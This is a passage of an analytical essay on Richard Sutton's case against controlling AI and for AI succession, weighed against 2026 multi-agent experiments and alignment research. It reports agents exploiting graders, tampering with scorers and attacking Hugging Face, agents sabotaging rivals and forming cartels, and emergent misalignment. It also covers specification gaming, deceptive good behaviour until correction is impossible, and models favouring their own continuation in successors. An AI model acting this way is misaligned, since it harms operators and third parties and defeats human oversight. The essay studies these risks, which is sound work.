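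*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. It is right to question this, because building advanced AI takes chip factories, power stations and stable trade, and a society in which most people had lost their income and influence might not keep these running. Unrest could also slow the process or start a political reaction. But the objection is weaker once AIs and robots can run the factories themselves, and an interruption through social breakdown would itself be harmful.

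Another reply is that humans could own shares in the companies that AIs run and live on the profits, as Hanson's retirees would. This would protect people who own enough shares, as long as the state enforces their claims. But states have respected such claims partly because they need human work and taxes, and the mechanism removes that need. Sutton could also accept most of the prediction and deny that it describes a catastrophe, since he expects ordinary humans to become less important. This defence would give up the promise of mutual benefit unless people still got something they wanted from the outcome.

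### Groups of AI agents in 2026

By 2026 developers were running AI agents in large groups, which provides some evidence of how they behave together. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that simulated a mathematics conference. A hundred agents, all running the same model, worked on 71 problems with a shared library, a message board and private messages. Their instructions forbade cheating. After 57 minutes the group had correctly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the group had exploited it to have the other 34 marked as solved.

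Most of the agents did not cheat. Clark reports that 9% exploited the flaw readily, 5% exploited it after hesitating, and 62% never learned of it before the problems ran out. The remaining 24% refused and protested. One stopped work until the organisers restored honesty, and another wrote on the message board, "This conference is a sham!" The protests failed because nobody was reading the complaints as they came in and the agents had no way to remove a false proof or penalise a cheat.

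The agents lacked the conditions for lasting cooperation. Cheats faced no retaliation, and each problem left the pool once someone had "solved" it, so an honest agent that took its time got nothing. DeepMind's researchers concluded that such groups already have some foundations of self-government but need institutions, such as a way to settle disputes and heavier penalties for worse offences. The lesson for Sutton is moderate, because agents without a ruler did try to uphold a norm but failed without the kind of enforcement that a society's laws provide.

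In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how cheating spreads. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail, and was told not to cheat. In the main model Vaid tested, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer had judged the cheat, rejecting it in nearly every case, 34% of the agents who saw it still cheated.

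Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When one of six teammates had cheated and the record carried no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning. Peers seem able to enforce a norm to some extent, but they struggle when the official scoring rewards agents that break it.

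Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule every time, and in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this. However, he tested only one Anthropic model, and he cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than its rival. If he is right, the success of decentralised cooperation depends partly on how developers train the agents beforehand.

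The most serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, not studying cooperation, and some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

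These agents cooperated effectively although nobody had put any of them in charge of the others. One agent organised much of the research into cheating, and some gave up their own tasks to gather information for the group. But their cooperation harmed OpenAI and Hugging Face. Sutton's phrase covers only the benefits to those who cooperate. A price-fixing cartel is also a group of independent agents working together for mutual benefit, and its customers need legal protection from it. If AIs found it easier to cooperate with one another than with people, humans could be in the customers' position.

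According to the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, at least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. A reader there asked for the agent's name so that people could honour it, and another criticised the restrictive terms on which OpenAI gave the investigators access. The investigation covered the agents' behaviour and reasoning, mostly during a single week. It did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the damage.

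Neither the DeepMind nor the OpenAI case tests Sutton's proposal directly. He has in mind agents with different goals who live alongside people and have something to gain from a shared future. DeepMind's agents were copies of one model with the same assignment, and most of OpenAI's ran on one internal model and faced similar tests. The agents in both cases had no property to lose, could not make binding contracts, and would soon finish their work. People tested them rather than traded with them. Sutton's proposal is therefore neither refuted by the agents' misconduct nor vindicated by the protests and the refusal.

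William Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues more generally in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group can be unsafe even if each member seems safe. He cites work showing that agents that each accept correction can form a group that does not. He also describes an Anthropic experiment that comes closer to Sutton's proposal. Claude agents shared a codebase but had slightly different goals, such as converting it to different programming languages. They often tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage, whereas human programmers would probably have discussed the disagreement.

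This may be a fault of training that developers can fix. In a simulated business competition, Claude agents lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals, and Anderson reports that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic removed certain training. Anthropic says that agents work well together when they can treat one another as tools, but stumble when they deal with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Sutton wants agents to cooperate under nearly those conditions.

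Desmarais (2026) reports for Euronews on a longer trial in which the company Emergence AI ran five simulated worlds of ten agents each for just over two weeks without human interference. Some of the worlds descended into theft, intimidation and collapse. The result is hard to interpret because agents in an invented world may partly be acting out stories like those in their training data. A better trial would give agents property, courts and human trading partners, and run for years. Even that trial could not safely include the case that matters most in the repeated game, where one side is strong enough to take everything.

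## April 2025: where would an uncontrolled agent's values come from?

No one controlled the agents that cheated in the 2026 cases, but the agents had not chosen their own aims. Developers had trained them on scored tasks, which probably explains why some of them focused on the grader. Alignment researchers raise a similar objection to the non-control principle in general. If people decline to choose an AI's values, the AI still doesn't choose them itself, because they come from its reward function, its training and the process that determines which AIs people keep and copy. Russell made part of this point when he replied that a machine choosing its own goals would need criteria for choosing.

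In April 2025, Sutton and his former student David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, set out a plan for where an agent's goals could come from. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) wanted agents that users can steer, which is hard to reconcile with the view that people should not control AI.

### An agent without a reward function

Suppose the designer of the cleaning robot deletes its reward function out of respect for the robot's freedom. The robot still uses temporal difference learning, which updates its estimate V(s) of how good it is to be in situation s:

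V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next situation, r is the reward on the way there, and α is the fraction of the error that the robot corrects at each step. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Without a reward function, r is always 0, and every estimate shrinks towards 0. Vacuuming the hall, standing still and driving down the stairs all end up looking equally good, so the robot has no goals of its own to pursue.

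The designer might install a reward that looks neutral, such as +1 whenever the robot meets something it failed to predict. The robot would then find projects that nobody had planned for it. But it would also get +1 for knocking over a vase, and its preference for novelty would still come from the designer.

Selection can shape values even when no designer intends it. Suppose 1% of a company's agents flatter their users, and customers therefore copy them 10% more each month than the others. The ratio of flatterers to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 10% a month, so flatterers make up half the agents after about four years.

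Values that somebody specified badly differ from values that nobody specified. If a designer wants an AI fitness coach to get people moving and rewards it for the steps on a tracker, the coach may learn to fake steps. The designer can check that behavior against what they intended. But perhaps nobody considered whether the coach may read its user's private messages to find out when she is lying about being ill. If reading them leads to more exercise, the coach will probably learn to do it. The designer has no stated intention to compare this behavior with, and is unlikely to test for it until somebody complains.

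Sutton's advice would prevent some bad specifications by discouraging people from specifying so much. But training and selection would then settle more questions that nobody had considered.

This doesn't show that an AI with inherited values is unfree. Humans got their first values from evolution and upbringing, and most people think humans can still be free. Sutton can consistently tell people not to override the goals of a successor that already exists, but he cannot consistently tell its builders to have no influence over its initial goals, because any way of building it influences those goals.

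### Rewards from the world, adjusted by the user

Silver and Sutton argued that AI had relied too heavily on human data. They cited AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems, as an example of a system that relied less on it. AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by humans, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. They expected future agents to learn similarly from streams of real-world experience lasting years.

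Such agents need rewards. At the time, developers often trained language models by having people judge answers that nobody had tried out. Silver and Sutton compared this to an expert judging a cake by its recipe. They preferred "grounded rewards", which measure consequences, such as whether someone who ate the cake liked it. These rewards can come from people's feedback or from measurements such as heart rate, exam results, profit or carbon dioxide levels.

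An agent that maximised one of these quantities for ever would be hard to use for anything else. Silver and Sutton wanted an AI that users could steer "reliably towards arbitrary user-desired behaviours". They suggested a neural network that computes the reward from the agent's observations of the world and its exchanges with the user. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps. If she asks to learn Spanish, it might use her exam results. The network is then adjusted according to how satisfied she is.

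Silver and Sutton described this in words, as an optimisation on two levels. One way to write it in symbols is to let φ stand for the adjustable numbers inside the reward network and r_φ for the reward it produces. On the lower level, the agent looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π, φ) = E[r_φ(x₀) + γ × r_φ(x₁) + γ² × r_φ(x₂) + …]

where x₀, x₁ and so on are what the agent observes at each step, and E is the average over what might happen. If a step is a day and γ is 0.99, a reward 100 days away counts for about 37% as much as one today, so the agent has good reason to plan months ahead. Call the policy it finds π_φ. On the upper level, feedback adjusts φ to raise

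S(φ) = the user's average satisfaction when the agent follows π_φ

For example, the Spanish tutor might begin with all the weight on exam results and drill its student on verb tables every evening. If she says she is miserable, the network might move some of the weight to minutes of conversation. The agent gets a reward at every step, but the student needs to give feedback only occasionally. Much of the appeal for Silver and Sutton was that a little human data could guide a great deal of independent learning.

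They added that the two levels can also be seen as a single objective. On this view, the agent's overall goal is good feedback from humans, and it builds the more detailed reward function to get that feedback.

The plan leaves open several questions that the 2026 blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* raises: which observations should become rewards, which signal should take priority when two conflict, and how later evidence should revise earlier learning. Saying that the reward function will adapt does not answer them. An answer would also have to prevent the agent from drifting away from what the user meant.

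### Does steering contradict the non-control principle?

Choosing an agent's goals is one of the main kinds of control Sutton rejects, but his own plan lets every user do it. According to Rifat, he had argued in Toronto two years earlier that granting advanced AI agents autonomy might one day be desirable, and even necessary.

Sutton could say that the paper is about tools. In Toronto he made an exception for self-driving cars, and a fitness coach may be similar. But Silver and Sutton expected these agents to have superhuman abilities, pursue goals over years, and think without using human language, which makes them sound more like early successors than like cars.

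Sutton's later warnings about centralised control suggest another reply. If a million people each steer their own agent, no government or company directs them all. This fits his political views well, but each agent would still be under a person's control.

The plan also looks worse if the agents are persons, since Petersen's objection to rewriting an existing person's desires would then apply. An agent that learns throughout its life has no clear point at which its makers have finished creating it, so any feedback that changes φ changes what an existing agent is working towards.

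The most natural way to reconcile the two positions is to steer the agents at first and release them later. Somebody then has to decide what happens to the upper level of the plan, which aims at the user's satisfaction. There seem to be three options:

- The builders could freeze φ, and the last user's settings would then become permanent. An agent that happened to be coaching somebody in Spanish on the day of its release would go on caring about Spanish exams.
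- They could let the agent adjust φ to earn more reward. It would then do best to make r_φ as high as possible whatever happens, and it would have no reason to do anything else.
- They could let the agent adjust φ by some other standard, such as the welfare of everyone affected. They would then have chosen its values after all.

The third option seems by far the best, and it doesn't require the builders to give the agent any more orders after its release. But before the release, they would have to do most of what alignment researchers want them to do.

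### A fitness coach that fakes steps

While users are still steering, the safety of the plan depends on their feedback, which can correct some problems but not others. In an invented example, a fitness agent's daily reward is the number of steps the tracker records divided by 1,000, plus 60 times the user's end-of-day rating from 0 to 1. The agent can coach her honestly, or it can send the tracker 50,000 steps she never took.

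| | Recorded steps | Rating | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest coaching | 8,000 | 0.9 | 8 + 54 = 62 |
| Faking, and the user notices | 50,000 | 0 | 50 + 0 = 50 |
| Faking, and the user does not notice | 50,000 | 0.9 | 50 + 54 = 104 |

If the user notices with probability p, faking earns 104 − 54p on average, which is more than 62 whenever p is below about 0.78. An agent that maximises its reward will therefore cheat unless she catches it nearly four times out of five.

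An obvious repair is to give the rating more weight. If the weight is w, honesty is the better policy when 0.9 × w × p is greater than 42, the extra reward from the fake steps:

| Weight on the rating | Honesty pays if the user notices faking more than | Raising the rating by 0.1 is worth as much as |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 78% of the time | 6,000 steps |
| 120 | 39% of the time | 12,000 steps |
| 600 | 8% of the time | 60,000 steps |

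The larger weight discourages faking, but as the last column shows, at a weight of 600 the agent gains more from raising the rating from 0.9 to 1 than from any amount of walking its user could manage in a day. The user might give a higher rating for better coaching, or for flattery. And if she never notices the fake steps, p is 0 and no weight is large enough to discourage faking.

Changing φ in other ways also helps, but only partly. After catching the agent once, the user might complain, and the network might learn to ignore anything above 20,000 steps. Undetected faking would then earn 20 + 54 = 74, so the agent would still cheat if the user noticed less than about 22% of the time. But a user who hasn't noticed any cheating gives the same rating of 0.9 as a user with an honest coach, so the two look equally satisfied on the upper level, and their feedback doesn't push the network to change.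 Over the years, feedback would tend to remove the cheating that people notice and leave the rest.

Silver and Sutton's example was an AI that makes paperclips. They thought signs of human concern could lead to a change in its reward function before it turned all the Earth's resources into paperclips. They compared this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games the system, and admitted that their approach offered "no guarantee of perfect alignment". The comparison is fair for harm that is visible and builds up slowly, but it also assumes that the AI will let people make the change.

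They acknowledged that agents acting on their own for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene, and that unfamiliar ways of thinking might be harder to interpret. But they also expected some safety benefits. They said an agent learning from experience could notice when its behaviour distressed people and change it, though the fitness agent could use the same skill to learn what its user never checks. They also thought the time needed for experiments in the physical world might slow down an AI that was improving itself. This is plausible for drug trials but offers little protection from agents that work on computers, such as those that attacked Hugging Face within a week.

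### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

Byrnes responded within weeks, in the article that also criticised Sutton's politics. He agreed that powerful AI would probably be reinforcement learning agents like these, but thought the plan for their rewards would produce AIs with a callous indifference to whether people live or die.

His main objection was specification gaming. A well-known case is a boat in the computer game *Coast Runners* that scored points by going round in circles, on fire, without finishing the race. Byrnes found much worse possibilities in Silver and Sutton's examples. An agent rewarded for its user's heart rate, sleep and steps could force her to exercise by threatening to kill her, drug her to sleep, or attach her tracker to a paint shaker. An agent given five years to improve somebody's Spanish could steal money around the world in case it was useful, and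 bribe the examiner at the end.

Adding a second level did not reassure Byrnes. He pictured a network that sets the weights on a hundred measurements, guided by a user pressing a "good" or "bad" button. If a powerful agent would behave dangerously under every setting of the weights, a clever way of choosing a setting does not help. He called this a hundred-dimensional "snake pit". Making human feedback itself the goal would bring back Russell's worry about manipulation.

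Byrnes offered to find the flaw in any reward function somebody wrote down, but he did not prove that every setting is dangerous. His examples are convincing for an agent that is both very capable and quite literal about its reward. Silver had said in a podcast that the overall goal would be to support human well-being, and that making such systems safe would still take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replied that this acknowledged the problem without solving it.

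Goal misgeneralisation is a different fault, which can occur even if the reward function is perfect. A planning agent judges a new plan by its value function, its learned forecast of reward, because the reward itself arrives only after it acts. The forecast may be accurate in familiar situations but badly wrong in new ones. Byrnes gave the example of people who refuse to try an addictive drug. The drug would be highly rewarding, but their learned values lead them to avoid it, so they never experience that reward. Some addicts take medicine that stops the drug from being enjoyable, which amounts to editing their own reward function.

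Most people approve of that choice, but it would worry a designer who wrote the reward function and expected the agent to follow it. Continual learning corrects many such mistakes, since the agent tries the plan, gets a poor reward and changes its forecast. Byrnes identified two exceptions. Correction comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible, such as altering its reward function or copying itself to another computer, and it never comes if the agent deliberately avoids the situation that would show it the mistake.

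The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that training strengthens whatever patterns of thought led to reward, and that the agent need not end up wanting reward at all. A robot rewarded for picking up rubbish may simply learn to look for rubbish. This is a useful correction to the fitness example, which assumes that the agent calculates its reward exactly. A real agent might learn never to touch the tracker's data, or it might become so fond of high step counts that it fakes them when no reward is available. Byrnes thought his case held either way, because it doesn't matter to the victim whether an AI is ruthless for the sake of reward or out of habit.

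### Will ordinary debugging fix it?

Engineers already deal with both faults by training an agent, seeing what it does, switching it off if they don't like the result, changing the reward or the training, and trying again. Byrnes thought this would work for some time and then fail badly. An agent that is good enough at planning will anticipate the engineers' intervention and plan around it, as it would any other obstacle. If its goals differ from theirs, its best plan may be to behave well until they can no longer stop it.

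Passing a safety test is then weaker evidence that an agent cares about people than it seems. Suppose half the agents a company might produce care about people, and the other half behave well only while someone can correct them. If both kinds pass the test 99% of the time, an agent that passes is still equally likely to be either kind.

Byrnes compared this with slavery, which can be profitable for the owners until there is a revolt. Sutton had used the same comparison in 2015 and concluded that people should stop trying to hold AIs down. Byrnes concluded that people should not build such AIs until they know how to make them care. An agent that was only pretending to care would not need to escape if people released it.

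Byrnes also thought that everyday experience misleads people about this. If you see Ahmed queuing for ice cream, you learn that he wants it and that queuing is a way to get it. Most people would also feel some pull to do the same, particularly if they like Ahmed. Byrnes argued that this pull comes from social drives in the human brain and that an agent without those drives wouldn't feel it. The agent might understand perfectly what Ahmed wants but use that knowledge only for its own ends.

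Some readers thought commercial pressure would produce a solution. One argued that an AI that fakes its results is not much use. If a million AIs doing research wrote papers that looked good to the grader but were wrong, AI progress would stall until somebody solved specification gaming properly. The methods that made AIs capable might then also make them safe.

Byrnes replied that companies could get useful work from an AI without giving it good values. They could tell it to earn a billion dollars and press a reward button only once the money was in the bank and they were sure that nothing was wrong. They could judge the result without knowing how to produce it, just as people can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. He expected this to work until the AI could seize the button. He did not expect it to work for alignment research, because people often find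 mistaken arguments about alignment convincing.

The reader answered that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one, and that people could use carefully confined AIs to do the alignment research. Another commenter thought the most important question was when the repairs would stop working. If they fail early, companies will have to invest in better ones. If they fail only after AIs have become very good at research, those AIs may already have solved the problem. The dangerous case is failure in between, when AIs can speed up AI research but cannot yet be trusted to make AI safe.

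A third commenter suggested that Silver could reply that alignment is a normal engineering problem and people will have time to work on it before AIs can do anything catastrophic. Byrnes answered that nobody can be sure the problem has a solution until somebody finds one. He guessed that one exists, because some very capable humans are also kind.

Events since then partly support each side. In April 2025 Byrnes himself expected companies to stop the flagrant lying of OpenAI's o3 model very soon, without any new ideas, but the attack on Hugging Face came more than a year later. However, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to cheat in every one of Vaid's trials, so training can evidently do a lot. None of this tests Byrnes's central prediction, which is about agents that can foresee a correction and prevent it.

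### Experiments on values nobody chose

Examples of bad behaviour don't always show what caused it. *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* objected to calling o3's lies "reward hacking", another name for specification gaming, because most of the examples came from ordinary use, when the model receives no reward. The lies might be a habit from training that rewarded lying, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whether that had happened. To find out how such habits form, researchers have to run the training themselves.

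In a study published in November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Anthropic gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time.

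Jan Betley and colleagues had found a similar spread in February 2025 without using rewards. In *Emergent Misalignment*, they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code and doesn't tell the user. On a chosen set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave none.

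In both studies, the effect depended on what the training implied about the behaviour. In Betley's experiment, it disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. At Anthropic, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting removed most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. Nobody chose the models' new attitudes to enslaving humans or sabotaging safety tools, which were a side effect of training on something else.

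An experiment from October 2026 comes closest to the question of succession, because it gave models a say in what came after them. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested what happens when a model learns what the word "I" refers to. They made five versions of each of five open-weight models and taught each version that it is something different: its weights, the process now running, its model family, its goal or its preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 short exchanges about identity, and a separate model checked that none of the exchanges stated or implied a preference, an intention or a value judgement.

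Hao and Ho then posed situations with a fixed set of options and sampled 64 answers to most of them. In one, a maintainer proposes to end a single feature of the system, for example by deleting every copy of its weights, while leaving its performance unchanged. In another, the model has built a more capable successor that has no goals or preferences yet. The model can train the successor to be its own continuation, to obey the old model ahead of the operator, or to follow the operator. In a third, the model prepares training material on six ideas of the self and can keep their shares equal or raise one to half of the total.

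| What the model learned to call "I" | Change in how often it refuses to end that feature | Makes the successor its continuation | Has the successor follow the operator | Favours its own idea of the self in the training material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | – | 4% | 96% | – |
| Its weights | +45 points | 11% | 85% | 77% |
| The running process | +52 points | 10% | 86% | 69% |
| Its model family | +27 points | 48% | 43% | 88% |
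| Its goal | +8 points | 44% | 46% | 77% |
| Its preferences | +24 points | 43% | 41% | 67% |

Most versions became readier to give up features they had not learned to identify with, so the models had not become more resistant to change in general. But the versions that a successor could carry forward, because it would share their family, goal or preferences, made the successor their continuation nearly half the time. When choosing among seven options for the training material, the models favoured their own idea of the self at least 67% of the time, compared with about 14% expected by chance.

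The models' choices seemed to favor their own continuation over spreading a belief. In a further test, they could give the successor their own family, goal or preferences, or different ones. They could also separately train it to identify with whatever it received. Those three versions passed on their own 94% to 98% of the time. The untrained models also passed on their own preferences in 98% of answers, so the experiment did not create this tendency.

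Hao and Ho conclude, "Declining to specify a self-boundary does not avoid one." OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid self-preservation as an end in itself but do not define the self, and Anthropic's constitution treats the nature of Claude's self as an open question. A model will still pick up some idea of what its self is from training, which is a small, measurable case of the objection about unspecified values.

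The results are limited because the models chose from a menu without building anything, and because each version came from a single training run. Hao and Ho describe models that make the successor their continuation as going against the operator's instruction, but the scenario offered this as a permitted choice, so choosing it was not disobedience. The experiment is better evidence of what the models favour than of whether they would break a rule to get it.

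Even so, it bears on the hope that free AIs would improve their values from one generation to the next. These models mostly passed on what they already had. If free AIs did the same, later generations would mostly keep the first generation's values, whether those were good or just an accident.

### From language models to the agents Sutton wants

Sutton does not expect successors to be language models. In 2026 he and his co-founder Khurram Javed discussed their new company, Oak Lab, in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He called language models an amazing breakthrough, but thought fluent language made up only about a quarter of intelligence. His main complaint was that a model's weights stop changing after its release. Oak Lab wants agents that keep learning from their own experience, form their own abstract concepts and use them to plan.

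Byrnes also distinguished sharply between language models and such agents. A language model first learns to predict human writing, and its predictions directly become its output. He therefore took the apparent kindness of the language models of 2025 as some evidence that they were fairly harmless. A reinforcement learning agent that watches a kind person learns only what kind people do. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he described a culture clash between a camp that expects future AIs to seek power ruthlessly and one that points out that neither humans nor language models behave that way.

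The results of Betley's team and of Anthropic may therefore not carry over in detail. They probably arise because a model trained on human writing has learned what sort of character writes sabotaged code, and adopts that character when training rewards the same behaviour. An agent that had hardly read any human writing would have no villains to imitate, so cheating at one task might not make it malicious at others, but it would also have no decent characters to imitate. Hao and Ho's method depends even more on language, since it changes a model's behaviour purely by describing what the model is.

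Specification gaming is much more likely to carry over. It already occurred in simple agents such as the boat, and it requires only a reward that differs from what people want and an agent capable enough to find the difference. Silver and Sutton want agents to discover strategies no human would think of, and some of those will probably be ways of cheating that no human would think to check for. Byrnes pointed out that other researchers at DeepMind were studying a training method meant to keep AIs from using effective strategies that people don't understand. He thought that method was too limiting, and regretfully agreed with Silver and Sutton that really powerful AI probably needs long-term goals.

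A company can test a language model before release and know that its weights will be the same the next day, but an agent that learns continually, as Sutton wants, may have changed by then. Sutton described a version of this problem for knowledge in the Sequoia Capital interview. He said that people check a language model's knowledge after training and then freeze it, whereas a mind that keeps changing needs something to stop it from "drifting off into crazy land". Part of his remedy is to give every weight in the network its own learning speed, with most changing very slowly so that new experience does not destroy what the agent already knows. If an agent's values are stored in a similar way, the same method might keep them stable too, but it would protect bad values as well as good ones.

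Sutton also expects people to stop training each agent from scratch. Once they have a capable agent, they will copy it, and each copy will keep learning from where the original left off. He foresees many minds with the same design but different experiences. The copies would later learn different things, but they would all start with the original's values, including any that its builders had never thought about.

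## September 2025: the four-step argument that succession is inevitable

Sutton thinks that AIs, or humans enhanced by AI, will end up with most of the world's power, whatever values they start with. He gave his reasons briefly in his Shanghai talk of September 2025 and more fully that month in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (2025). The argument has four steps:

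1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans" is inevitable. Patel accepted all four steps and the conclusion, but they disagreed about how to respond. Sutton encouraged people to think positively about succession, while Patel wanted to influence how it goes.

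### How likely, and how soon

Sutton told Patel that the four claims "seem clear and sure to happen". He was less certain in 2015, when he estimated in his slides that human-level AI had a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040, and about a 90% chance of ever arriving. He wrote that it would not arrive if people destroyed themselves first.

Sutton gave new odds at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. He saw a 10% chance that people would understand intelligence deeply by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040, according to the Chinese-language report *When Will the "Era of Experience" Have Its ChatGPT Moment?* (Jin, 2026). These odds are roughly comparable to his earlier forecast, because the slides defined the creation of human-level AI as the point when people understand intelligence well enough to design beings as intelligent as themselves.

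The passing of time, rather than a loss of confidence, explains the drop from 25% to 10%. Suppose Sutton had spread his 25% evenly over the fifteen years from 2015 to 2030. By 2026, eleven of those years had passed without success by his standard, which uses up about 18 of the 25 points. That leaves 7 points for success before 2030, out of 82 for all the outcomes still possible, or about 8%.

| | By 2030 | By 2040 | Never |
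|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton's odds in 2015 | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| The same odds after eleven years without success | 8% | 39% | 12% |
| Sutton's odds in 2026 | 10% | 50% | – |

His newer odds are therefore slightly more confident than his old ones would imply, but the range of dates is still very wide, so calling succession inevitable gives people very little idea of how long they have to prepare. In *A Conversation with Sutton, the Father of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also by Jin, he gave 2040 as the industry's median estimate for general intelligence and said it could come ten years earlier or twenty years later. His slides had also projected that a computer would become world champion at Go in 2025, but AlphaGo beat the top-ranked human player in 2017.

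Doubts about the steps also add up. If each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. For the conclusion to be 99% likely, each step would have to be about 99.75% likely. Giving every step the same probability is a little unfair to Sutton, because the claim that nobody speaks for humanity describes the present and is plainly true. Most of the doubt is about the later steps.

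### From understanding intelligence to having power

Sutton's case that researchers will succeed is strong. He argued in 2015 that if people are biological machines, somebody will eventually work out how they function, and that there is a lot of money in doing so. In 2026 he told Jin that no technical secret can be kept forever. Human brains prove that matter can be intelligent, though the problem may still be too hard for humans to solve.

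The argument doesn't need all of this step, because people can build very capable systems without understanding them well, as they have done with language models. If anything, that makes succession more likely, but it weakens Sutton's later claim that people should be proud of designing their successors.

Progress also seems unlikely to stop at the human level. The human brain had to fit into a skull and run on food. Sutton pointed out in his slides that engineers can use materials evolution never had and can test changes much faster. Game-playing programs passed the best humans without slowing down at the human level, and Patel noted that AlphaZero, a later program, would beat the already superhuman AlphaGo every time. But a board game has fixed rules that a program can know completely, whereas acting in a government or a market means dealing with many other minds.

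Sutton stresses this difference. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he and Khurram Javed explained their "big world hypothesis", that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. Every agent therefore has to rely on crude approximations, and two equally complex agents can't fully model each other. A superintelligence would still have a large advantage over people, but the hypothesis gives some reason to doubt that it could foresee and outmanoeuvre everyone.

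The last step, from intelligence to power, is the least secure. Sutton likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". The rest of that ability includes money, weapons, legal authority and allies. Presidents are rarely the most intelligent people in their countries, and they employ many people more intelligent than themselves. Sutton could answer that the differences between humans are tiny, and that the better comparison is between humans and chimpanzees, whose fate now depends almost entirely on humans. That is a fair reply, but humans have forms of control over AI that chimpanzees never had over humans. They build AI systems, choose the systems' goals and own the buildings where the systems run.

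### Could power stay with the people who direct the AI?

The four steps don't rule out a government having a superintelligence that does whatever its officials ask. The AI would be more intelligent than anyone else, but the officials would have the power, so this would not be a succession to AI. It might still be a terrible outcome for everyone else, since the officials would no longer need popular support.

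Sutton could rule it out in two ways. He could add that nobody can make a superintelligence obey for long, which was the practical part of his argument from slavery. As the discussion of willing servants showed, this applies to an AI that wants to be free but not to one that wants to help. Or he could say that the officials' authority would become a formality. They would approve recommendations they couldn't evaluate, because governments that stopped to check would fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment makes this quite plausible, but the outcome depends on competition, which agreements between governments might limit.

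The conclusion covers succession to "AI-enabled" humans as well as to AI, and a president with a superintelligent adviser is presumably AI-enabled. If such a president counts as a successor, succession is very likely but compatible with people keeping control. The conclusion is much more dramatic if only AIs or radically altered humans count, but it then needs one of the extra premises.

Another part of the interview suggests that the most intelligent AI might not prevail either. Sutton imagined an AI that sends a copy of itself to study a subject such as Indonesia, then merges what the copy learned into its own mind. He warned that the new material could contain viruses or "hidden goals" and that "you can lose your mind this way". An AI that absorbed everything it could might learn fastest but then fall under the control of something it had absorbed, so a more cautious rival that learned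 less might outlast it.

The warning is also in tension with his advice to humans. By his account, a sensible AI would carefully check another mind's goals before letting that mind influence its thinking, even if the other mind began as a copy of itself. People who want to check an AI's goals before giving it influence over their society are cautious for much the same reason.

### Has anyone managed to slow a technology down?

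Sutton's argument uses the absence of a world government to suggest that nobody can stop the other steps. But people can limit one technology without agreeing on how to run the world. In 1987, despite their rivalry, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and each let the other's inspectors watch.

The record of such efforts is mixed. That treaty got rid of nearly 2,700 missiles, but it collapsed in 2019. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the fifteen to twenty-five that President Kennedy feared there might be by the 1970s. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons but secretly went on making them on a huge scale, and the convention provided no inspectors to detect this. Verification and the number of parties that have to comply both seem to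 make a large difference.

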